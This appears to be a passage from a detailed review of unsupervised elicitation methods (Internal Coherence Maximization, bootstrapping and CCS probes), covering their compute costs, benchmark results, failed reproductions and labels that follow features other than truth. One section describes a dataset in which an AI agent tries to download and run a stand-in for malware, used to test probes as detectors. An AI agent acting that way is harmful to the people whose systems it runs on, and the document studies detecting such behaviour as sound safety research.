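The weight α therefore also controls how selective the search is. Wen and colleagues always start with α = 50 because a large α usually gives better labels. It can also make the search reject new labels so often that it stalls, in which case they lower α to 20 or 30. They base this decision on the speed of the search, not on validation data, so the adjustment doesn't use human labels.

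Cooling too fast can make the process settle on a narrow set of answers before it has explored enough. Qiu and colleagues saw this in their experiments with Gibbs sampling, a related method that repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it at random, according to the probabilities given the answers to all the other questions. They deal with it by keeping the temperature moderate and stopping early.

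It is hard to know when to stop the search early without reference answers. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, using settings they had confirmed with its developers. The labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, inferred the opinions and preferences of different groups, such as people in 13 countries, using the same temperatures and keeping α at 50. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labelling, which offers some protection against an unlucky start. One configuration worked well on all their datasets, but they warn that very different data may need other settings.

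Mahbub and colleagues also used the individual terms of the sum to find uncertain labels, which are those with a low probability given the others. For the three countries where ICM had done worst, they supplied human answers to the questions with the least certain labels, fixed those answers and ran the search again. The score fell in all three cases, as expected when fixed answers leave the search fewer options. Accuracy on other questions rose, however, so the labellings with higher scores were less useful.

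### Why the cost grows with the square

To test a new label, the algorithm has to compute the score of the whole set, which takes a separate forward pass (one run of a prompt through the model) for each labelled example. With 100 labels in the set, testing one more takes about 100 passes. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a whole search therefore averages at least about n/2 passes per label, where n is the final number of labels, and the total grows with n².

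Labelling 256 examples takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 256, or about 33,000, passes. Labelling 2,560 examples, the size of the TruthfulQA and arithmetic training sets, would take about 3.3 million if the search treated them as one set. Splitting them into ten separate batches of 256 would reduce this to about 330,000, but the labels in one batch would not have to fit with those in another.

These totals are based on every step adding a label, and they leave out the extra scoring that repairs need. In a test with 128 examples, Wen and colleagues needed an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on the arithmetic solutions. One version of their appendix reports these figures as forward passes, which would make ICM appear to need far less computation than it does. The prompts also get longer as the set grows, so the amount of text the model has to process grows faster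 than n² unless the software can reuse its work on the parts that prompts share.

Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200s, which are high-end AI processors, to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B. Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours for a single search. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used only a random sample of 2,024 moral judgements from a collection of about 1.7 million because of the computation involved.

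Bootstrapping is an alternative that takes less compute. The model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples in the prompts for the next. This avoids scoring the whole set, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of labels. With up to 128 examples in each prompt, Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their experiments because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

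### Folds and fine-tuning

The original search is also hard to apply to long texts because many labelled examples have to fit into a single prompt. Wen and colleagues list this as one of its main limitations. A single example in the data that developers use to train assistants can run to thousands of tokens. The search is also slow because it handles one example at a time.

Wen and colleagues therefore designed a scalable variant that replaces few-shot prompts with fine-tuning. The model learns from the other labels through training, so they no longer have to fit into the prompt. Predicting each label from all the others would require fine-tuning a separate model for every example. The variant leaves out a group of examples at a time, so fewer models need to be trained.

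The method first has the model label the whole dataset without any examples, and repairs the conflicts between labels. Then it splits the data at random into groups called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on the labels in all the other folds, uses that model to relabel the fold, and repairs the conflicts again. Once every fold has new labels, it merges them, trains the model on the full set, and starts another round with a new split. With 6,000 examples and ten folds, each round needs ten models trained on 5,400 examples each, plus one trained on everything. Leaving out one example at a time would need 6,000 models per round instead of ten. The ten models can train and relabel their folds in parallel.

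Logically related examples always go into the same fold. If the claims "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" were in different folds, a model could learn the label of one during training and give the other the opposite label. Such labels would be easy to predict from one another even if they had nothing to do with which reply was better.

The repair is also simpler, because computing U for every consistent option would mean fine-tuning a model for each. In each group of related examples, the algorithm finds the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to be consistent with it. If the model is most confident that 5 pencils is right, the solutions that give 4 and 2.3 become False. This works less well when the label it is most confident about is False, because ruling out 2.3 doesn't settle whether the answer is 4, 5 or neither.

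A commenter on the LessWrong post that announced ICM described the general idea as a search for the consistent labels that score best in k-fold cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers train a model on most of a dataset, test it on the part they left out, and repeat this for each part. They normally take the labels as given and use the result to judge the model, but ICM uses the same kind of test to judge the labels. The original version puts a single example in each fold, and the scalable variant uses larger folds.

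The scalable variant also gives up some of the original's safeguards. It never computes U, so new labels always replace the old ones, even when they fit together less well. It also starts from zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, a starting point that often trapped the original search. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels can average out scattered mistakes. But if the first labels are systematically wrong, for example because the model tends to mark long solutions True, the same mistake will be in the training data for every fold, and each new model can learn it.

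## What the label search achieved and which parts did the work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM by using it to label a training set, fine-tuning the same base model on those labels, and measuring the model's accuracy on separate test examples. They compared this accuracy with the accuracy from training on golden labels. The training sets were small, with at most 2,560 examples. Training on ICM's labels came close to the accuracy of training on golden labels, but later work found that much simpler methods do too.

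### Accuracy on four tasks

On TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels gave an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for golden labels. On the arithmetic solutions, ICM's labels gave 77.0% and golden labels gave 78.1%. On Alpaca, where one person labeled each training example, ICM's labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the human labels.

Wen and colleagues also chose a task at which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one the man wrote. Prompts with ICM's labels gave 79.7% accuracy, and prompts with golden labels gave 80.5%. People hired online got about 60%. These people judged only 100 test pairs, so their true accuracy could be between about 50% and 70%, but even 70% is well below the model's.

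| Task | Base model | Zero-shot | Unsupervised probe | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Arithmetic solutions | Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person each) |
| Author's gender | Llama 3.1 70B | about 65% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) |

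The probe is the 2022 method of Burns and colleagues. For the GPT-4o column, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model, answer each training question ten times and took the majority answer as the label. A Llama base model did better with its own labels, even though GPT-4o had already learned from a large amount of human feedback.

The Alpaca result is uncertain because ICM beat the human labels by only 2.5 points, and with 933 test examples, chance differences in which examples were chosen could easily move each accuracy by 1.5 points. The human labels were also at a disadvantage, because each was one person's opinion while the test labels were majority votes.

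Wen and colleagues thought at first that their results were too good to be true. They reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them got similar results with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether the Llama models had memorised the benchmarks, and cited the near-chance zero-shot accuracy as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because the case for ICM is that zero-shot prompts fail to bring out things the model knows, which could include memorised answers. Stronger evidence against memorisation is that they had changed the format of the arithmetic and TruthfulQA questions to true-or-false judgements.

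### Reward models and an assistant

Companies train assistants with a reward model, which scores replies so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM could replace the human labels used to train such a model. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons between replies from the data used to build the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. The ICM search labelled 6,000 of them, or about 1.5%. A first reward model trained on those labels labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set.

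The final reward model, built on Claude 3 Haiku, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. A reward model trained on the human labels scored 72.2%. Wen and colleagues then used each one to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the two assistants' replies, and the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of the comparisons. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant, so neither assistant was close to a commercial one.

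A later version of the paper uses Claude 4 Sonnet, and its results are more mixed. The assistant trained without human labels did better than the one trained with them on chat and safety, but worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models trained on 512 and 5,000 pairs of replies. Training with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. When both methods had 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly ahead on Haiku and behind on Sonnet.

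Two difficult parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on maths, account for much of ICM's deficit on Sonnet. Most of the reward models were close to chance on these parts, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Sonnet had apparently learned something from the labels that ICM couldn't find in the base model. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are superhuman at the task. ICM came closer to golden labels with the larger Llama model on TruthfulQA, but its advantage over human labels in the reward-model tests was smaller with the stronger model.

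### What Wen and colleagues varied

Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels about as accurate as ICM's would have worked as well, since base models may simply tolerate wrong labels. They prompted the Llama models with labels that matched ICM's accuracy but had mistakes in random places. ICM's labels gave substantially better results on every benchmark. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

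This shows that accuracy isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that a model needs ICM's search to produce good labels. Random mistakes follow no rule, so they make the task harder to infer from the examples. A model's own mistakes usually follow some pattern, and so would the mistakes in labels it produced with a much simpler method.

Wen and colleagues also started the search with a handful of labels that were all wrong. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only moderately. Starting with correct labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting with random ones, with slightly less variation. The result with wrong labels is reassuring about the risk that ICM will find a good labelling with True and False swapped, because the search started from a small labelling of that kind and mostly corrected it.

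Removing the logical consistency constraint made the results moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, it made the search almost always end in the degenerate solution, giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues say that removing the constraint often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged and mainly makes the results more variable. They conclude that mutual predictability is the most important term, and suggest that it also enforces subtler kinds of consistency that nobody could write down as rules.

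This argument has two problems. Someone without reference answers can't tell which run was best, and ICM's score doesn't help, because degenerate labellings score well on mutual predictability. More importantly, none of these experiments removes mutual predictability while keeping everything else the same.

### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a reanalysis that approached the question from the other side. They identified five things that could explain ICM's accuracy:

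- prompts with a few examples, even if the labels are random
- bootstrapping, or reusing the model's predictions as examples
- using only the most confident predictions as examples
- logical consistency
- mutual predictability

They then built simple methods from the first four and measured how much of the gap between zero-shot and golden-label accuracy each one recovered. If zero-shot prompts give 50% accuracy and golden labels give 70%, a method that reaches 65% recovers 75% of the gap.

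Prompts with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap on the three main benchmarks. Fine-tuning in several rounds on labels generated with these prompts recovered 62–96%. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so the gain from the prompts must come from the examples themselves, which show the model the kind of question and the expected form of the answer. Mutual predictability, or anything else about the labels, can therefore explain at most 7–47% of the few-shot gap.

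How close random labels come to golden labels varies by task. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of the accuracy with golden labels, so the benchmark is nearly useless for comparing ways of choosing labels. On the arithmetic solutions, random labels reached at most about 61%, while golden labels reached about 68%. The gender task was an exception, because random labels made the model perform significantly worse than it did with a zero-shot prompt.

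Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. Shrivastava and colleagues started with zero-shot predictions, put eight of them in each prompt to get better predictions, and then used up to 128 of those in the final prompts. With logical inconsistencies repaired between rounds, this recovered 83–100% of the few-shot gap, and the fine-tuned version recovered 91–99%. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuning figures imply that ICM recovered about 97% on TruthfulQA and 96% on the arithmetic solutions. ICM therefore has no clear lead over bootstrapping, which never computes ICM's score.

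Repairing contradictions among the predicted labels made a large difference. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with no other step almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and the arithmetic solutions, though not for TruthfulQA. Choosing only confident predictions made little difference after the first round.

The repair is a simple rule, but it helps a lot because it makes the model compare competing answers instead of judging each one alone. Suppose a model tends to agree with claims, so it gives both "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" a high probability of being true. If it judges them separately, it labels both True, and one label must be wrong. The repair gives True only to the claim with the higher score, so the tendency to agree cancels out. A model that ranks answers well but puts its cutoff in the wrong place can gain a lot from this.

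The bootstrapping method was also tested under favourable conditions that a user might not have. Shrivastava and colleagues filled its prompts with equal numbers of True and False predictions, which suits datasets where about half the claims are true. They call their test conditions idealised for this reason, and because truth was the most salient feature and every example had a definite answer.

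### Larger training sets

Matching golden labels on about 2,000 examples is a fairly weak test. The arithmetic and Alpaca datasets have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples, accuracy with golden labels rose by roughly ten points. Most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

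The collapse happened when the model kept generating new labels for itself during training, so each round's mistakes could feed into the next. Labelling the data once and keeping the labels fixed prevented it. But fixed labels from bootstrapping were no more useful on the large set than on the small one.

Shrivastava and colleagues think that a small training set mostly brings out what the model can already do, while a large one teaches it something new. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward models fit this explanation, because 5,000 human labels helped on exactly the difficult tests where ICM was close to chance. ICM might also fall behind on large training sets, but Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test this because it was too expensive to run.

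### The leak in TruthfulQA

ICM is most accurate on the benchmark where its consistency rule uses the golden labels. Wen and colleagues' blog post describes a weaker rule, under which two different answers to the same question can't both be correct.

The rule in the experiments reveals much more. If a question comes with five answers, there are 32 ways to label them, but the rule allows only two: the correct labelling and its reverse. Suppose the model would judge each answer correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. The rule lets it use all five judgements to choose between the two labellings, and choosing the one that matches most of them would be right 84% of the time.

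The leak can also affect mutual predictability. In the question about Europe's biggest city that isn't a capital, four false answers name four different cities. If the search marks them all True, the prompt contains an obvious contradiction. This may lower the model's probabilities for those labels and make all False easier to predict, even if the model can't identify any particular answer as wrong.

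It is hard to say how much of the 90.9% comes from the leak. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, which also removed the leak, the results were only moderately worse. In *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, the GitHub user mychiffonn also left out the consistency repair and got just 56–60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples across four runs. That was a small, informal test with a different model, so the low scores may be due more to the model than to the absence of the leak. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule for a fair comparison, so it is also unclear how much the leak contributed to their bootstrapping results with consistency on TruthfulQA.

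### Failed reproductions and a stray space

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's accuracy with the published code. Besides the collapse on Alpaca, their label accuracy on the gender task reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues report 79.7% on a test set, which labels that poor would be unlikely to produce. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Two later teams did get good results from ICM on other data, so the problem may be the published code or particular datasets rather than the idea.

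They also found that the prompts in the published code ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends with a space is unusual, and in the training data a number often follows it. The model completed "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when a space was added at the end, it produced a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with random labels more.

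This makes the two teams' numbers hard to compare. The space may have lowered the accuracy of both ICM and the methods Wen and colleagues compared it with, and Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't rerun ICM successfully without the space. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for zero-shot prompts and 78% for golden labels, whereas Wen and colleagues had about 65% and 80%. If the newer figures are right, any method had only about three points to recover, instead of 15. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the numbers differ, but think the prompt may be part of the reason.

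### Moral judgements and group opinions

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions with four base models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and more accurate than those from the chat versions of the same models, whether or not the chat versions were given examples. On the ETHICS benchmark, the gains depended on the kind of question. For Mistral 7B, accuracy on commonsense judgements rose from 67% to 96%, but on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

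The golden labels in these datasets are the opinions of crowdworkers and other members of the public, so a high score means that ICM recovered what many people think. That is useful, but it is different from finding the right answer when people get it wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models give the same human rights to 213 groups of people. ICM got 4.1% of the statements wrong, compared with 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models. The correct label for each right is the same for every group, and mutual predictability is higher when labels follow a regular pattern like this. ICM may therefore have an advantage on this test that it would lose on one where the correct labels differ between groups.

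Mahbub and colleagues used ICM on survey questions whose answers differ between countries or political groups. They put the answers ICM inferred for a group into prompts, which a model then used to predict more of that group's answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on a survey of national opinions, compared with 71.2% for the real answers. On a survey of American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Smaller models did less well, recovering about half to two-thirds of the gain from real answers on the national survey. For OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples were worse than no examples on three of four datasets. Results also varied by country. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

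### What is left for mutual predictability

In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher reported that a version of ICM for probes closed nearly all of the gap with supervised training on several standard datasets. After mentoring follow-up work, the researcher added that they were now "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The older probe from Burns and colleagues had turned out to do about as well on those datasets. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, thought that consistency and words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the task descriptions mattered much more.

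However, as Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge, bootstrapping also often makes labels easier to predict from one another, because it chooses each new label by conditioning on earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that simple bootstrapping approximately optimises coherence, the joint probability of all the answers, and that ICM optimises a variant of it. If so, the success of bootstrapping shows that a method can find mutually predictable labels with little computation, but leaves open whether that predictability makes them useful.

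Mahbub and colleagues have the best evidence that labels which fit together make better examples. They changed some of ICM's labels at random until the set was less coherent but equally accurate, to within half a percentage point. Prompts with these labels did about eight points worse than prompts with ICM's original labels on both opinion surveys, and on the national survey they were no better than a zero-shot prompt. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets. Like Wen and colleagues' test with random mistakes, the comparison includes no bootstrapped labels, so it doesn't show that ICM's compute-heavy search is a better way to find coherent labels than bootstrapping.

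Wen and colleagues have not replied in the comments under the reanalysis. In separate comments online, Wen maintains that unsupervised elicitation could work for superhuman tasks, but does not address which part of ICM is responsible for its results. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to work on such tasks, since they could fail wherever a mistaken human belief is both consistent and salient. Neither team reports a direct test of ICM's score, which would keep the search and the repairs, accept new labels without regard to mutual predictability, and use the same prompts throughout.

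## When labels follow a feature other than truth

If someone marks every left-wing political statement True and every right-wing one False, the labels are consistent and easy to predict from one another, but they carry no information about which statements are accurate. Researchers ran into this problem before ICM, when they looked for truth in a model's internal activations.

### A probe trained on contradictions

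The 2022 probe by Burns and colleagues uses a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns a yes-or-no question into two texts, one true and one false, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS records the model's activations at the end of each text. To remove the obvious difference caused by the last word, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. The hope is that most of the remaining difference within a pair has to do with truth.

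The probe then turns the activations into a probability that each text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible, averaged over all the questions. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The confidence loss also has a degenerate solution of its own, because a probe could give both texts a probability of 0.

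| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for the pair in the first row. The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means yes or no. Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation that gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used the golden labels for this one choice.

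CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, well below the 83.7% of a probe trained on golden labels. But it depended less on prompt wording than zero-shot prompting did, and a CCS probe trained on one task often worked on others. One trained on Amazon product reviews, for example, averaged 71.8% across the datasets. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models represent truth similarly across tasks.

They also tried a probe that ignored consistency. It used the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most (the first principal component in PCA). This probe scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature inside models. But the result would look the same if both methods found whatever feature was most salient, and that happened to be truth on these datasets.

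### Why the loss can't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions perfectly satisfies this kind of consistency. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would satisfy it.

The proof is to build a probe from any feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the question has the feature, the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0. If it doesn't, the probabilities are swapped. They always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and in this example it answers yes to exactly those questions that have an even number of letters.

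A second theorem covers probes whose outputs fall between 0 and 1, as they do in practice. The proof starts with any probe, perhaps a very accurate one, and any other set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the proof replaces both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 minus their value. A pair with 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer changes from yes to no. The sum goes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same with Farquhar and colleagues' correction to the original formula, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

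Training may never produce a probe for the number of letters, because CCS normally uses a linear probe, which can only pick up features that the model represents linearly. The theorems show that a low loss is no evidence that the probe follows truth. Which of the features it can read the probe follows depends on factors including the prompt, the model and the training method.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, identified one of these influences by training probes on each part of the loss separately. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss. A probe can be confident about many texts only if the activations vary a lot along its direction, so the confidence loss favours prominent features. The consistency loss,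 which expresses a rule of logic, therefore contributed less to CCS's accuracy than the confidence loss did.

Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability to address this problem, and it does rule out some features. If labels depended on the number of letters, a base model would probably not infer the pattern, and the labels would score little better than random ones. But labels that follow any feature the model can readily infer from examples can score just as well as true labels. The method therefore favors true labels only if they score higher than these alternatives.

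The version of ICM for probes seems to offer even less protection. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues say it is about as accurate as CCS because both methods look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. In that setting, mutual predictability has much the same effect as the confidence loss in CCS.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

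Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether probes follow other features in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and one of their tasks was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. The simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS gave different results from different random starting points, and a substantial number of its probes identified the word 100% of the time.

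A stray "Banana" is unlikely to turn up in real data, but opinions are common. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, which was randomly positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's view accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. With another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the probes followed Alice's view only after she had repeated it several times.

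Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. Each text contained her verdict and a proposed answer, so a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two words matched.

Another experiment avoids this difficulty because Alice never states a view on the question. In the examples, she correctly identified the topic of a text unless it was a company, in which case she gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes had learned the task, since they still did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

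In all these experiments, a probe trained on golden labels worked well. The model therefore represented the right answer, but the unsupervised methods found a different feature.

Even sensible changes to a prompt can affect which feature the labels follow. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, but someone without reference answers couldn't have found out which prompt was better.

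Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would avoid crude distractions like the added words but still confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can imitate. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and such beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough truth-like features for people to examine each and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many.

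The later work on group opinions fits their prediction. When Mahbub and colleagues named a group in the prompt, ICM found labels that were about as useful as the group's real answers. They intended this, but it shows that one set of questions can have several good labellings, one for each point of view. On the survey of American political groups, the labels improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, perhaps because Independents' opinions follow a less familiar pattern. Models prompted with ICM's labels also contradicted themselves less often than models prompted with the real answers, because people's actual opinions are less consistent than the most coherent version of them.

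### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". The poem with "sun" was always the correct answer, but in the prompt they only asked which poem was better. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

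A labelling based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent, and a model could probably have learned the rule from a few dozen examples. ICM didn't find it because nothing directed the search toward it. Wen and colleagues say that the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Qiu and colleagues' theoretical work gives a more general condition, which is that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's prior expectations approximate the process that produced the correct labels well. A preference for poems containing the word "sun" is very improbable under any such prior.

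A human judge would also have failed this test, so the result mainly shows the limits of a vague task description and is weaker evidence about truth. Although accuracy was near chance, the labels weren't necessarily random. They may have followed some other idea of quality unrelated to the sun, and a user who saw only the labels might have found them sensible.

A commenter on the announcement by Wen and colleagues reported a similar experience after trying ICM on a set of moral dilemmas. When periodically asked to explain its labels, the system settled on a contrast between restraint and sticking to principles on one side, and assertiveness and taking risks for a moral end on the other. The commenter compared this to PCA because the method had found a major way in which the answers varied. A model's account of its own labels isn't very reliable evidence, but the split looks more like a difference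 in personality than one between right and wrong.

Unsupervised elicitation methods rely heavily on a clear task description, since the prompt is the only place where a user can say which feature to label. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested how much such instructions help by giving GPT-3 models few-shot prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well, then checking which one the models used on new examples. The models strongly preferred sentiment to superficial features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words could shift them towards another feature, but often couldn't overcome a strong preference.

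### Professors and politics

Canavan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this problem on recent models. They built datasets that lacked the idealised conditions of the usual benchmarks because another feature was more salient than truth, one label was rare, or some questions had no factual answer.

They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it takes less compute. They also tested CCS, PCA and a supervised probe. The probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, to see whether training on easy questions carries over to harder ones. None of the methods involved fine-tuning. The results are good evidence about the general approach, but they don't show how well ICM's search would have done.

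In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

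The professor was right half the time, so labels that always followed the professor would be 50% accurate. For example, if a method followed the professor on a third of the problems and labeled the rest as before, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. Most methods' labels therefore followed the professor only in part, whereas in some of the earlier experiments labels followed Alice completely.

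The results on political statements are more worrying, because nobody had planted a cue. The statements came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method mostly labelled political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. But almost every method still matched the labels for political leaning better than those for accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Only ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions, avoided this.

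Comments from news sites gave a similar result. Most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception here, although it had failed on the political statements.

Canavan and colleagues think political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model than truth, but they infer this from the labels and don't measure salience separately. A small model may also know too little about whether a politician's claim is accurate, in which case its labels would follow political leaning instead. That would be a problem for users too, since they want help with questions on which truth is hard to judge.

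### Rare threats and missing examples

Anyone looking for dangerous behaviour is likely to have many harmless examples and very few harmful ones, which should be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is false, every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true. CCS subtracts the average of each group to remove the effect of the last word, and this should also remove the difference in truth. The same should happen if every claim is true.

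On arithmetic solutions, the CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, the probes did as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain the asymmetry. Perhaps incorrect solutions differ more in how obviously wrong they are, and subtracting an average leaves those differences intact.

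The good result didn't carry over to the more realistic task of telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The sequences came from experiments in which an AI agent either did its assigned work or tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

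When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 75%. It ranked 87% of pairs correctly with Llama 3.1 70B. Its training data contained no command sequences, so the shortage of malicious ones couldn't affect it. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked only 67% correctly, less than the 75% that CCS could reach with that model on balanced data. Training on easy questions may therefore carry over to hard ones only in a fairly capable model.

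Balanced data didn't solve the problem either. In a blog post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to features such as answer length. The dataset is also flawed, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. This could have made the task easier, since a method could separate some of the sequences by recognising the weaker model's style, without judging whether the commands were safe.

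### Confidence about questions of opinion

Some questions have no factual answer, and a good method should not confidently label answers to them true or false. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with statements of political values, such as whether the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental part of personal liberty. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and the political statements scores in between.

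The measure is the share of the total variance in an equal mixture of arithmetic and political scores that comes from within the arithmetic scores. If a method treats both kinds of question alike, the share is 50%. If the political scores have the same average as the arithmetic ones but a third of the standard deviation, it is 90%. Every unsupervised method, and every method trained on easy questions, stayed below 60%. Some of these methods ranked arithmetic solutions well, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the low figures.

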